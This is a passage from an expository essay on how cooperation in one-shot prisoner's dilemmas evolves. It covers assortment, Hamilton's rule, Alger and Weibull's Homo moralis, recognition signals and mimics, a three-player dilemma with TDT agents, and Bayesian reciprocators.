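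The agents don't have to reproduce for this to happen. Suppose each agent compares its latest score with that of a randomly chosen member of the population and, if the other agent scored higher, copies that agent's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. This kind of imitation also produces the replicator dynamics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Skyrms (1999) defends the replicator equation as a model of cultural evolution on the same grounds in *Reply to critics*.

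A forum post called *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* uses this model to explain races to the bottom in general. In one example, companies that don't want to pay fair wages displace all those that do. In another, cancer cells outcompete normal cells until the organism dies. The mathematics is correct, but it depends on random pairing. Normal cells in a body descend from a single cell, so a cooperating cell is surrounded by other cooperators. This helps explain how bodies could evolve.

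### When like meets like

Assortment is the degree to which agents meet their own type more often than they would under random pairing. Suppose a fraction *x* of the population cooperates, and each agent meets its own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − *r*)*x*, a difference of *r*.

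With the usual payoffs, a cooperator scores 3*r* + 3(1 − *r*)*x* on average and a defector scores 1 + 4(1 − *r*)*x*. Cooperators do better if

*r* > (1 + *x*)/(3 + *x*)

This is the threshold for superrational cooperation again. There, *r* was the correlation that an evidential reasoner believed in, and *x* was *g*, the probability that an unconnected player cooperates. The match holds for any payoffs. Cooperators have higher fitness if

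*r* > [(P − S) + *x*(T − P − R + S)] / [(R − S) + *x*(T − P − R + S)]

The formulas for evidential reasoning and selection agree because both compare how cooperators fare with how defectors fare. An evidential reasoner relies on her beliefs about the other player, while selection depends on how often each type actually meets cooperators.

If *r* is 0.4, cooperators score 0.2 − 0.6*x* more than defectors on average. They therefore become more common when they make up less than a third of the population and less common when they make up more. The population settles at one third cooperators, whatever mixture it started with. At that point a cooperator meets another cooperator 60 per cent of the time, a defector meets a cooperator 20 per cent of the time, and both score 1.8 on average.

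The long-run outcome is very sensitive to *r*:

| Assortment (*r*) | Long-run share of cooperators | Long-run average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 0.35 | 8% | 1.2 |
| 0.40 | 33% | 1.8 |
| 0.45 | 64% | 2.4 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 3.0 |

Defection is evolutionarily stable when *r* is at most one third, and cooperators disappear when *r* is below that value. Cooperation is stable when *r* is at least one half, and cooperators then take over. Between these values, neither is stable and the two types coexist.

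Cooperators and defectors coexist because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the advantage of defecting grows as cooperators spread. With other payoffs, it can shrink instead. If T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0, defecting gains 1 point against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. With an *r* of 0.6, cooperators then take over if they start as more than half of the population and die out if they start as less than half.

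### Hamilton's rule

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperators do better than defectors whenever *r* is above 1/3, whatever their share of the population. More generally, if cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, cooperators spread when *rb* > *c*.

Biologists call this Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who used it in the 1960s to explain why animals help their relatives. A gene that makes an animal help its sister can spread even if helping leaves the animal with fewer offspring of its own, because the sister may well carry the same gene. In the rule, *r* measures how closely the two animals are related.

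Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, calculate the assortment *r* for siblings in a simple case where each child inherits its type from one of its two parents, with equal chances and independently of its siblings. If a type is very rare, a child of that type almost certainly has only one parent of that type, so each of its siblings has a one-half chance of sharing it. The assortment is exactly one half, however common the type is. For half-siblings, it is one quarter.

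When the benefit is three times the cost, full siblings meet Hamilton's condition but half-siblings don't. With the usual payoffs, an *r* of one half is just enough for cooperators to take over, although their advantage shrinks to zero as their share of the population approaches 100 per cent. Siblings could therefore evolve to cooperate in one-shot dilemmas without recognising a connection between their decisions, or even making decisions.

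### Skyrms on evidential reasoning and evolution

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1994) argues in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* that the right framework for evolution with assortment is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the standard statement of evidential decision theory. A type's fitness is its average score, weighted by the probability that a member of that type meets each type, much as Jeffrey weights the possible outcomes of an act by their probability given that act.

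Skyrms also adapts Jeffrey's idea of a ratifiable decision, roughly one you would still endorse assuming you had finally made it. The evolutionary counterpart is a type that still does best once nearly everyone belongs to it. Skyrms argues that this is the right way to extend evolutionary stability to populations with assortment. His framework covers assortment from any source, including kinship, limited movement, signalling and the ability to detect what others will do.

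He concludes that selection can favour a strictly dominated strategy, as the cooperators in the table above illustrate. Akin's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes random pairing. He also concludes that if correlation is perfect, selection must favour a strictly efficient strategy. Each type then meets only itself, so the type that does best against itself spreads. Skyrms (2007) explains this using the payoff table. With random pairing, you compare payoffs down a column, where 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, but with perfect correlation you compare them along the diagonal, where 3 beats 1.

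A causal decision theorist can accept everything Skyrms says about fitness, so the evolution of cooperation does not vindicate evidential decision theory. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that cooperation in a one-shot dilemma can evolve when similar agents meet, even though defecting remains rational. Selection acts on an agent's lasting type, which a single choice does not change. A cooperator whose sister is probably also a cooperator would still score 2 points more by defecting once, because the sister's type would stay the same.

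Selection could also preserve a mistake in reasoning. People are often said to go wrong in Newcomb's problem by confusing cause with correlation, and Barrett et al. (1999) raise the possibility that the same confusion explains some of the behaviour Skyrms attributes to evolution. The two explanations are compatible, because if *r* is high enough, agents that confuse correlation with cause will cooperate and leave more copies than agents that don't.

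### Being right about the other player and still losing

Although the formulas look alike, *r* depends on who meets whom, while an agent's decision correlation is one of its beliefs, so the two numbers need not be equal.

Suppose *r* is 0.2, but an evidential reasoner acts as though the correlation were 0.6. Because 0.6 is above the highest threshold for the usual payoffs, the reasoner always cooperates and scores 0.4 + 0.8*x* less than a defector. Selection therefore removes agents that overestimate the correlation in this way. It also removes agents that underestimate it when *r* is high. If *r* is 0.6 and an agent thinks the correlation is 0.2, it defects and scores at least 0.4 less than a cooperator. Mistakes that don't change an agent's move don't affect its score, so selection doesn't necessarily make these beliefs accurate.

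A superrational agent can be right about the correlation and still score less than a defector. Suppose superrational agents make up 90 per cent of a population, the rest always defect, and everyone pairs up at random. Each superrational agent correctly thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other player will choose as it does. It expects 2.7 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. But the defectors also meet superrational agents 90 per cent of the time, so they average 4.6 points.

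The superrational agents' decisions are strongly correlated with each other, but *r* is zero because defectors are as likely as superrational agents to meet a superrational agent. Superrational agents cooperate because mutual cooperation is better for them than mutual defection, but selection compares their payoffs with those of the defectors in the same population.

If the superrational agents know their share of the population, they keep cooperating only while it is above one third, because below that they expect less than 1 point from cooperating. Their share falls to roughly that level, and then they defect. Everyone now scores 1, so selection no longer favours either type, whereas unconditional cooperators would have continued to decline. Cooperation has stopped, but the superrational agents remain and could start cooperating again if chance raised their share above one third.

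### Selection for what agents want

The agents considered so far follow fixed rules. Alger and Weibull ask which preferences selection favors when agents choose their own moves. Their agents can be selfish, altruistic, averse to inequality, committed to a particular move, or almost anything else. Each agent chooses the move it most prefers, given accurate expectations about how the population behaves, and its score determines how many copies it leaves.

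One family of preferences turns out to be special. Write π(*m*, *n*) for the score an agent gets by playing *m* against *n*. A member of this family, which Alger and Weibull call *Homo moralis*, plays whatever *m* gives the highest value of

(1 − κ)π(*m*, *n*) + κπ(*m*, *m*)

The first part is the agent's actual score against the other player. The second is the score it would get if the other player made the same choice. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 cares only about its actual score, while an agent with κ = 1 cares only about the second score, which is how Hofstadter's superrational players choose in a symmetric game.

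Alger and Weibull's main theorem is that selection favours the *Homo moralis* whose degree of morality equals the assortment, measured in the limit as a new type becomes very rare. When assortment is constant, this limit is *r*. A population of these agents can resist any rare type that behaves differently, as long as each agent has only one best reply to the way the others play. If mutation can produce an agent committed to any possible strategy, then a type that settles on a single way of playing that differs from theirs can be invaded.

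In the proof, a rare mutant playing *m* among residents playing *n* meets another mutant with probability *r* and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is (1 − *r*)π(*m*, *n*) + *r*π(*m*, *m*). A *Homo moralis* with κ = *r* maximises this same expression. Residents of this type therefore already play the strategy that would be best for a mutant, and a mutant that plays anything else does worse.

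The same expression gives the expected score of an evidential reasoner who assigns probability κ to being entangled with the other player. If κ equals *r*, she therefore chooses just as the favoured *Homo moralis* does. *Homo moralis* makes that choice because it wants, to some extent, to do what would be best if both players did it, not because it thinks its move is evidence about the other player's.

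For the usual payoffs, Alger and Weibull's formulas imply that the favoured agents always defect if *r* is at most 1/4, always cooperate if it is at least 2/3, and randomise in between. When *r* is 0.4, they cooperate about 43 per cent of the time, whereas a population of fixed cooperators and defectors settles at 33 per cent cooperators.

The numbers differ because an agent that randomises can cooperate a little more or a little less. If one member of a pair of defectors switches to cooperating, the pair's total score rises from 2 to 5. If the second switches too, it rises only to 6. The first bit of cooperation therefore adds more to the total than the last, so some cooperation can survive with less assortment, but full cooperation requires more. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, each switch adds 2 points, and both models give Hamilton's threshold of 1/3.

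Selfish agents do badly in many games when there is any assortment, but not always in the prisoner's dilemma. When *r* is at most 1/4, a *Homo moralis* with the right degree of morality also defects, so selfish agents score just as much. Selfishness also does no harm when an agent's score doesn't depend on anyone else's move.

We can therefore infer more from the theorem about how agents will behave than about why. An altruist who valued the other player's score at 0.4 of its own could also settle at 43 per cent cooperation here, although the two motives lead to different choices in other games. Suppose two players score nothing if they make the same move, but if their moves differ, the one playing A gets 2 and the one playing B gets 1. If everyone else plays A, a selfish or fully altruistic player will play B, and its partner will get 2. A player with a κ of 1 will toss a coin, because that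 is the best policy for everyone to follow, and its partner will get only 1 on average, half of what the selfish player's partner gets.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions that agents can't see each other's preferences and can't choose whom they meet. Earlier research found that if agents know each other's preferences, selection can favour preferences that depart from pursuing one's own score. Alger and Weibull also leave out mimicry and partner choice, which could make cooperation easier or harder to sustain.

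### Where does assortment come from?

Assortment can come from staying close to home as well as from kinship. In a model by Martin Nowak and Robert May, agents occupy the squares of a grid and play the dilemma with their neighbours. Cooperators can form clusters and protect each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three examples, all with S at 0. When T is 2.8, R is 1.1 and P is 0.1, defectors take over within six generations. If T is 1.2 instead, cooperators and defectors coexist in a repeating cycle. When T is 1.61, R is 1.01 and P is 0.01, cooperators and defectors keep invading each other's territory without ever settling into a stable pattern.

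The assortment thresholds may explain this. In the second example, a cooperator gives up 0.1 and the other player gains 1.1, so cooperators would need an *r* of only 1/11. In the first, the threshold rises to about 0.63 once cooperators are common. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because assortment on a grid changes as clusters grow and break up.

People also tend to deal with others like themselves. Alger and Weibull imagine business students who form partnerships after graduating. A teacher at one school changes how she teaches ethics, and 40 of the 100 students in her class adopt new values. If graduates have a 50% chance of choosing a partner from their own class, *r* is about 0.2, which is too low for any cooperation with the usual payoffs.

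If graduates can tell who was in their class, however, selection can favour different behaviour towards classmates and outsiders. When someone with the new values meets a classmate, there is about a 39 per cent chance that the classmate shares them, but there is no such chance with an outsider. With the usual payoffs, the favoured agents would cooperate about 41 per cent of the time with classmates and never with outsiders. Alger and Weibull suggest that the same could apply to groups based on language, religion or nationality, so assortment could support cooperation within these groups without increasing it between them.

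Assortment is harder to justify when agents choose their own strategies. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, raise this objection to Skyrms's account of fairness. Skyrms uses a game in which two players each demand a third, a half or two thirds of a cake, and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. With random pairing, some populations end up with everyone demanding half, but others settle into an even mix of players who demand a third and players who demand two thirds. When Skyrms adds an assortment of 0.2 for everyone, this mix almost disappears as an outcome.

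But only the players who demand half have a reason to seek out their own kind, because modest players get a third whoever they meet and greedy players get nothing from each other. When D'Arms and colleagues applied the assortment only to those who demand half, the mixture of modest and greedy players reappeared. When they also let greedy players avoid each other to the same degree, the set of starting populations that led to this mixture grew by about 67 per cent. Reducing the payoffs of players who were choosy increased it by about another 13 per cent.

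The prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty. Cooperators and defectors both do better against cooperators, and a defector scores 5 against a cooperator but only 1 against another defector. If the two types are equally common and cooperators meet each other 70 per cent of the time, defectors can meet cooperators only 30 per cent of the time. Assortment therefore depends on which type has more control over the pairing. Cooperators might gain control by recognising and refusing defectors, but this gives defectors a reason to disguise themselves.

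Assortment can also evolve. Suppose a population of defectors pairs up at random, and a rare mutant type appears that cooperates and meets its own kind with probability *s*. The cooperators score about 3*s* and the defectors about 1, so the cooperators spread if *s* is above one third. A mutant that sought out its own kind but still defected would gain nothing. Selection can therefore favour assortment and cooperation together, even in a population that began with neither.

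Assortment can erode once everyone cooperates, because cooperators then score 3 whether they seek out their own kind or pair up at random. If seeking lowers their score at all, selection favours those who stop. When *r* falls below one half, a rare defector scores more than 3 and starts to spread. Being choosy then becomes advantageous again, so the population may go through cycles or settle at a level of assortment that keeps some defectors around. Where kinship or geography fixes *r*, cooperators cannot stop assorting, which probably makes their cooperation more secure.

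### How high stakes affect selection

Most of an agent's fitness comes from things other than one-shot dilemmas, so selection removes cooperators slowly. Suppose every agent leaves 100 copies of itself however it plays, plus one for each point it scores in a dilemma. If half of the population cooperates at the start and agents pair up at random, cooperators take about 410 generations to fall below 1 per cent. Without the extra 100 copies, they would take four generations.

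Multiplying the payoffs by ten reduces the 410 generations to about 45. Having each agent play ten ordinary dilemmas instead of one gives almost the same result. A dilemma that one agent in a hundred faces, with payoffs a hundred times larger, has the same average effect as an ordinary dilemma that every agent faces. Selection pressure therefore depends on how often the dilemma occurs multiplied by how much is at stake.

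Neither the frequency of dilemmas nor their stakes change the assortment, *r*, that cooperators need, just as higher stakes left the threshold for superrational cooperation unchanged. Higher stakes eliminate cooperators faster if *r* is too low and help them spread faster if it is high enough. When dilemmas are both rare and minor, selection may be so weak that chance matters more, particularly in a small population.

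The frequency of dilemmas and the size of their stakes are interchangeable only if the population is large and agents meet their dilemmas independently. A type is much more likely to die out if all its members lose at once. For example, a type that triples in nine generations out of ten and leaves no copies in the tenth averages 2.7 copies per generation, more than a type that always doubles, but it goes extinct in the first bad generation. If high-stakes encounters can ruin most of the cooperators in the same generation, average scores understate the risk that cooperation will die out.

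It can also be hard to tell how often agents have faced a one-shot dilemma. D'Arms and colleagues argue that a game can explain how behaviour evolved only if situations with that structure were common enough. They doubt that even Axelrod's trench warfare example was a prisoner's dilemma, because soldiers at the front had no obvious incentive to shoot first.

If one-shot dilemmas are rare, selection may shape behaviour in them mainly through other encounters. Suppose an agent can't distinguish one-shot dilemmas from repeated dealings, and a habit of cooperating gives it one extra copy in each of 99 repeated dealings. In a single one-shot dilemma with a cooperator, the habit leaves it with two fewer copies than defecting would, for a net gain of 97. If the payoffs in that dilemma were 50 times larger, the agent would have 100 fewer copies instead of two, and selection would begin to remove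 the habit.

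## Can superrational agents survive by recognising each other?

Superrational agents lose to defectors under random pairing because a defector is as likely to meet a superrational agent as another superrational agent is. If superrational agents could tell who they were facing, they could cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. Their survival would then depend on how well they recognise each other and how easily a defector can pass for one of them.

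### The secret handshake

Arthur Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, describes a "secret handshake" mutant, which carries a signal and looks for the same signal in others. Carrying the signal doesn't lower the mutant's payoff. The mutant plays as the others do when it meets players without the signal, but when two mutants meet, they play a strategy that is better for both.

Suppose everyone in a population defects and gets 1. Then a few mutants appear who cooperate with anyone who gives the handshake and defect against everyone else. If they make up a share *s* of the population, they average 3*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 2*s*, while ordinary defectors still get 1. The mutants also get 1 against defectors, because they defect too, so they have an advantage however rare they are.

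Signallers are vulnerable to mimics, which give the handshake and then defect. A mimic gets 5 from each signaller it meets, and the signaller gets 0. If *m* is the mimics' share of the population, mimics average 2*s* + *m* more than signallers, so they replace them over time. Once there are more than two mimics for every signaller, even ordinary defectors do better than the signallers. Eventually everyone who gives the handshake defects, so it no longer identifies cooperators. A new handshake could then start the process again.

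Robson's argument is about games with more than one evolutionarily stable strategy, where mimics may be harmless. Suppose two hunters each get 4 if both hunt a stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If one hunts a stag and the other hunts hares, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3. Signallers can invade a population of hare hunters by hunting stags with each other. A mimic that gives the signal and then hunts hares gets 3 from a signaller, which is less than the 4 that signallers get from each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by betraying a signaller than by cooperating with one, so cooperation based on the signal doesn't last.

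Superrational agents would cope with mimics a little better than signallers that follow a fixed rule. If they know how common mimics are, they stop cooperating once mimics outnumber them two to one, as they do under random pairing when their share falls to one third. Selection then no longer removes them, but they also lose the benefit of the handshake.

### How accurate does recognition have to be?

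A recognition signal can still be useful if mimics sometimes fail to copy it. Suppose agents pair up at random, and two superrational agents recognise each other with probability *q* and otherwise both defect. A defector passes as superrational with probability *e*. The payoffs are 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

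When two superrational agents meet, each gets 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, on average. A superrational agent that meets a defector gets 1 − *e*, and the defector gets 1 + 4*e*. If superrational agents make up a share *x* of the population, the average scores are:

- superrational agents: 1 − *e* + *x*(2*q* + *e*)
- defectors: 1 + 4*ex*

Superrational agents do better when *x*(2*q* − 3*e*) is greater than *e*. So, provided 2*q* is greater than 3*e*, they gain ground when

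*x* > *e*/(2*q* − 3*e*)

If *q* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.05, superrational agents need to be about 3 per cent of the population to spread. If *e* rises to 0.3, they need to be a third. At 0.45 the threshold reaches 100 per cent, so they can't spread however common they are. In general, they have to recognise each other more than twice as often as they mistake a defector for one of their own.

Checking also takes time or energy. If this lowers a superrational agent's payoff by *k* points per meeting, the threshold rises to (*e* + *k*)/(2*q* − 3*e*). The table gives this threshold when *q* is 0.9.

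| Cost of checking (*k*) | *e* = 0.05 | *e* = 0.15 | *e* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 19% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 48% | 89% |
| 1 | 64% | 85% | No share is enough |

A modest loss of payoff from checking raises the threshold a great deal, because superrational agents bear it in every meeting but benefit only when they meet each other. If every payoff is ten times larger and checking still takes off 0.5, the threshold at an *e* of 0.05 falls from 33 per cent to about 6 per cent. If checking takes nothing off, the threshold is 3 per cent at either scale.

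Agents could also be stricter about whom they accept. If they recognised each other only half the time, but mistook a defector for one of their own only once in a hundred meetings, they would need to make up just 1 per cent of the population to survive. But they would average only 2 points even if they made up the whole population, compared with 2.8 when *q* is 0.9. Strictness therefore helps most when superrational agents are rare, and lowers their average payoff once they are common.

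The example assumes that two superrational agents either both recognise each other or both fail to. If each judged the other separately, one would sometimes cooperate while the other defected. The pair would then get 5 points between them, instead of the 2 they get when both defect. This would raise their average score from 2.8 to 2.89. At an *e* of 0.45, superrational agents could increase their share of the population if they already made up more than about 83 per cent of it.

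### Getting started, and the pressure from mimics

A 3 per cent threshold is low, but a new type starts well below it in a large population. The first few superrational agents hardly ever meet each other, and they lose a little each time a defector passes the test. In a small population, chance could raise their share above the threshold.

A little assortment, for example from living near relatives, would also be enough. If a rare superrational agent meets its own kind with probability *r*, it does better than the defectors around it when *r* is above *e*/(2*q* + *e*). With *q* at 0.9 and *e* at 0.05, that threshold is less than 3 per cent. Cooperators that can't recognise anyone need an *r* of at least a third with these payoffs. Weak recognition and weak assortment can therefore start cooperation together when neither could alone.

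The error rate won't stay at 0.05, however, because selection acts on defectors too. A defector that passes as superrational more often scores more, and the gain grows with the share of superrational agents in the population. Raising *e* from 0.05 to 0.45 earns a defector an extra 0.08 points per meeting when superrational agents are 5 per cent of the population, and 1.52 points when they are 95 per cent. If the disguise takes half a point off a defector's score per meeting, it is a net loss in the first case and a net gain in the second. Superrational agents are thus most likely to face good mimics just after they have become common. If the mimics then make them rare again, disguises become a net loss and may disappear, which would let superrational agents recover.

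### Tags and neighbours

Some models of cooperation use a visible tag with no built-in connection to behaviour. Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod (2006) placed agents on a grid and had neighbours play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each agent had one of four colours and two inherited rules, one for neighbours of its own colour and one for neighbours of other colours. Successful agents were more likely to leave offspring in an adjacent space. Over time, most agents came to help their own colour and refuse to help other colours.

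In this model, a mutant can keep its colour and refuse to help anyone. Such a mimic does well at first, but its offspring settle beside it, and soon most of their neighbours are mimics who don't help them. Colours support cooperation by making relatives easier to pick out. Suppose a fifth of an agent's neighbours are relatives with its colour and rules, and the rest are strangers of random colours. A quarter of those strangers, or another fifth of all its neighbours, share its colour by chance. Half of the neighbours with its colour are therefore relatives, so the assortment among them is 0.5, compared with 0.2 among all its neighbours. With the usual payoffs, 0.2 is too low for cooperation and 0.5 is just enough.

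If offspring scattered at random, a neighbour's colour would no longer indicate its rules once mimics had spread. Tags like these can therefore strengthen existing assortment but can't replace it. Superrational agents meeting strangers from across a large population would need a sign that is hard for defectors to copy.

### When agents can see what others want

The motive itself would be the hardest sign to copy. Alger and Weibull's agents can't see each other's preferences, but other economists have studied what selection favours when agents can see them.

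Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya let every possible preference compete. *Dynamically Stable Preferences* (Norman, 2004) summarises their results as showing that, if agents can see each other's preferences, an outcome is stable only if it is efficient. With the usual payoffs, this rules out mutual defection. As with the secret handshake, mutants can invade a population of defectors by recognising each other, cooperating among themselves and defecting against everyone else. But unlike a handshake, a visible preference can't be faked, because an agent must actually prefer to return cooperation to look like one that does.

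If agents can't see each other's preferences, this advantage disappears. An agent that prefers to defect gets the same treatment as everyone else and scores higher. Dekel and colleagues found that the conditions for stability are then the same as if agents inherited their moves, so only defection is stable in a prisoner's dilemma with random pairing.

They also considered agents that see the other player's preferences with probability *p*. Their conclusions for the two extremes mostly hold when *p* is slightly below 1 or slightly above 0. The recognition formula gives a rough idea of what happens in between. Suppose agents cooperate unless they can see that the other player is a defector. These agents always cooperate with each other, so *q* is 1. They also cooperate with a defector whenever they can't see its preferences, so *e* is 1 − *p*. They can resist a rare defector only if *p* is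 above one half.

Norman studies a different kind of imperfect information, in which agents observe both players' preferences with slight error. His agents differ only in a fixed bonus they attach to one of the moves. This bonus affects their preferences but not their fitness.

Suppose the fitness payoffs are 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. An agent values cooperating at an extra 1.6 points. Cooperating is then worth 4.6 to it against a cooperator, compared with 4 for defecting, and 1.6 against a defector, compared with 2 for defecting, so it prefers to match the other player's move. When two such agents meet, they read each other slightly imprecisely, and this leads both to choose the move that is better on average if the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. That move is cooperation,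 which is worth 3.1 on average, compared with 3 for defection. Both would defect against an agent with no bonus. Norman proves that a range of bonuses supporting cooperation is stable in dilemmas of this kind, and that mutual defection isn't.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no fixed bonus can make an agent both cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, because the first requires a bonus above 2 and the second a bonus below 1. Defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector with these payoffs, so Norman's result is reversed and populations that defect are stable. A superrational agent avoids the problem because its willingness to cooperate depends on who it is facing.

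### A three-player dilemma

Recognising other players perfectly may not be enough for superrational agents to survive if they can't direct cooperation at the right ones. *Decision Theory Paradox* (2011), a post on the website LessWrong, gives an example centred on agents that follow timeless decision theory (TDT). A TDT agent chooses as though it were settling what every agent running the same decision procedure will do. In a symmetric game, identical TDT agents reason as superrational agents do.

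In each round, an outside power picks three agents at random, wipes their memories and shows each of them the others' source code. An agent that defects gets two children, which are near-copies of itself. An agent that cooperates gets none from its own move but gives three children to each of the other two. The three agents then disappear and their children join the population. Each agent wants as many children as possible, and doesn't care about grandchildren or about other agents of its type.

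If a TDT agent meets two DefectBots, it gets no children by cooperating and two by defecting, so it defects. If it meets one other TDT agent and a DefectBot, it knows that both TDT agents will make the same move. Each gets three children if they cooperate and two if they defect, so they cooperate. Three TDT agents also cooperate, since each gets six children if they all cooperate and two if they all defect.

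| The three players | Children of each TDT agent | Children of each DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| Three TDT agents | 6 | – |
| Two TDT agents and a DefectBot | 3 | 8 |
| One TDT agent and two DefectBots | 2 | 2 |
| Three DefectBots | – | 2 |

The second row causes the trouble. By cooperating, the two TDT agents gain one child each and give the DefectBot six. If TDT agents make up a share *y* of a large population, they average 2 + 2*y* + 2*y*² children and DefectBots average 2 + 6*y*². TDT agents do better when they are in the minority and worse when they are in the majority, so the population settles at half of each. Everyone then averages 3.5 children, compared with 6 in a population of TDT agents alone. (The post says the TDT agents' rate of reproduction falls by more than 70 per cent, but this compares their total children per round, 5.25 against 18, when only half the players are now TDT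 agents.)

Different payoffs make the result much worse. Suppose defecting gives a player 200 children, while cooperating gives 201 to each of the other players. Two TDT agents facing a DefectBot still cooperate, because each then gets 201 children instead of 200, and the DefectBot gets 602. The population settles at 100 DefectBots for every TDT agent.

TDT agents do even worse against CliqueBots, which in this game cooperate only if both other players are CliqueBots. Three CliqueBots get six children each, as do three TDT agents, but a CliqueBot that meets two TDT agents defects and gets eight. In a population of only these two types, CliqueBots have more children on average, whatever their share. If DefectBots are also present, TDT agents can outgrow a few CliqueBots for a while, but CliqueBots eventually take over.

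### Did the TDT agents make a mistake?

Several readers replied that the TDT agents hadn't lost anything. The agents had tried to maximise the number of their own children and had succeeded. On this view, the paradox arises because the post judged them by their share of the population instead.

The answer key to *Decision Theory Paradox* attributes the problem to the agents' short-sighted preferences. If they cared about distant descendants, they would refuse to cooperate whenever a DefectBot was present. They would then average 2 + 4*y*² children while DefectBots averaged 2, and would take over whatever their starting share. When the two types are equally common, this policy initially lowers the TDT agents' average from 3.5 to 3 and the DefectBots' from 3.5 to 2. The TDT agents' average then climbs towards 6 as the DefectBots disappear.

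One commenter thought this answer missed part of the problem, because an agent may look far ahead and still care more about its number of descendants than its share of the population. If one policy gives its type X offspring and control of the population, and another gives it X + 1 offspring but leaves it in a minority, an agent that counts descendants picks the second. Selection can then favour its rivals, even though the agent got what it wanted.

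Another objection is that even short-sighted TDT agents may not behave as the post says. Douglas Knight pointed out that earlier rounds change the population from which agents' opponents come. If all TDT agents decide alike, cooperating alongside DefectBots also means they will meet more DefectBots. An agent that cares only about its own children therefore has a reason to want a policy that keeps DefectBots rare. The post's author accepted that the simple calculation wasn't enough, but doubted whether first-round agents would follow such a policy, since it would leave them worse off to benefit later agents.

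CliqueBots aren't the best possible agents either, because no strategy is best against every opponent, as in the two-player game. If two versions of CliqueBot each cooperate only with their own version, whichever is already more common wins. CliqueBots can also miss chances to cooperate. Two TDT agents who meet an agent that always cooperates will cooperate and get six children each, while two CliqueBots in the same position defect and get five each.

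A superrational agent that recognises a defector in the two-player dilemma can withhold all help from it, but in the three-player dilemma it can help a fellow cooperator only by helping the defector too. A group of superrational agents could then survive only by sometimes refusing to cooperate when cooperating would immediately benefit every one of them.

### Judging agents by what they have done

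Most agents can't read each other's code or see each other's preferences, but they may be able to infer those preferences from behaviour. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this, called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff plus the other player's payoff multiplied by the probability it assigns to that player sharing its preferences. It therefore values both payoffs equally when it is certain that the other player shares its preferences, and only its own when it is certain that the other player doesn't.

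The Reciprocator starts by assuming a 50 per cent chance that a stranger is another Reciprocator. It divides the remaining probability among the other types in the population, such as selfish players and altruists, who always count everyone's payoff equally. Suppose Alice can keep what she has or give up 1 so that Bob gets 3. If she gives, Bob becomes more confident that she is a Reciprocator or an altruist, and if she doesn't, he concludes that she is probably selfish. But if Bob had just refused to help her, her refusal could be a fair response, so it counts much less against her. Giving to him anyway would suggest that she was an altruist.

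To do this, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him. The Reciprocator avoids an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs by reasoning from what both players have seen and assuming that both draw the same conclusions from it.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested Reciprocators against selfish players and altruists in populations of ten. Players could give up some of their own payoff to benefit others, and the possible losses, gains and options changed with every decision. The most successful types spread, and the researchers calculated how common each type would be in the long run.

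Selfish players did best when the same pair met fewer than three times in private. A Reciprocator helps a stranger at first, because half of the stranger's benefit of 3 is worth more to it than its own cost of 1. A selfish stranger takes the help and gives nothing back, and the game ends before the Reciprocator can learn to stop helping. With three or more meetings, Reciprocators became the most common type. When pairs met nine times, Reciprocators remained the most common as long as players accidentally made the wrong move less than 30 per cent of the time.

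In another set of simulations, no pair met more than once, but everyone could watch some of the other players' decisions. Selfish players still did best when few decisions were public, but when enough were, Reciprocators became the most common type and average payoffs rose sharply. This result held even when players made the wrong move more than 20 per cent of the time, but selfish players won again when observers misread at least 7.5 per cent of actions. Reciprocators assume that everyone has seen the same events, so a single misreading can leave them with different opinions of the same player without their knowing it.

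Each pair in these simulations plays only once, but one game can affect later ones. If Alice publicly refuses to help Bob, she saves 1, but Reciprocators who saw her may each withhold 3 from her later. She therefore has a reputational reason to help Bob that she wouldn't have in an isolated one-shot dilemma. Selfish players win in the simulations with few public decisions, which are the closest to an isolated dilemma.

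Watching other players gives them a reason to behave well and also shows what they are like. Superrational agents need only to know what the others are like. Suppose Bob learns that Alice once helped a stranger when she had no reason to think anyone would find out. Concern for her reputation can't explain this, so it gives him some evidence about her motives that still applies in a dilemma with no later consequences. But he would need evidence that she reasons superrationally, because a superrational Bob will defect if she is simply kind.

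Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that the Reciprocator's behaviour is a signal that nobody can fake without adopting it. A tag could make a player more trusting at first, but a mimic with the right tag would reveal itself after defecting a few times. This protects against mimics only in a long series of games, since a mimic in a one-shot dilemma needs to defect only once. The selfish players in their simulations considered only the current game, so they never built up a good record to exploit later.

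A more patient mimic could save its defection for the game with the most at stake. Suppose it cooperates with superrational agents in ten ordinary dilemmas, then defects in an eleventh where the payoffs are ten times larger. It gets 80 points in total, while an agent that cooperates throughout gets 60, and their records are identical until the eleventh game.

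## Does selection favour quick cooperation or careful thought?

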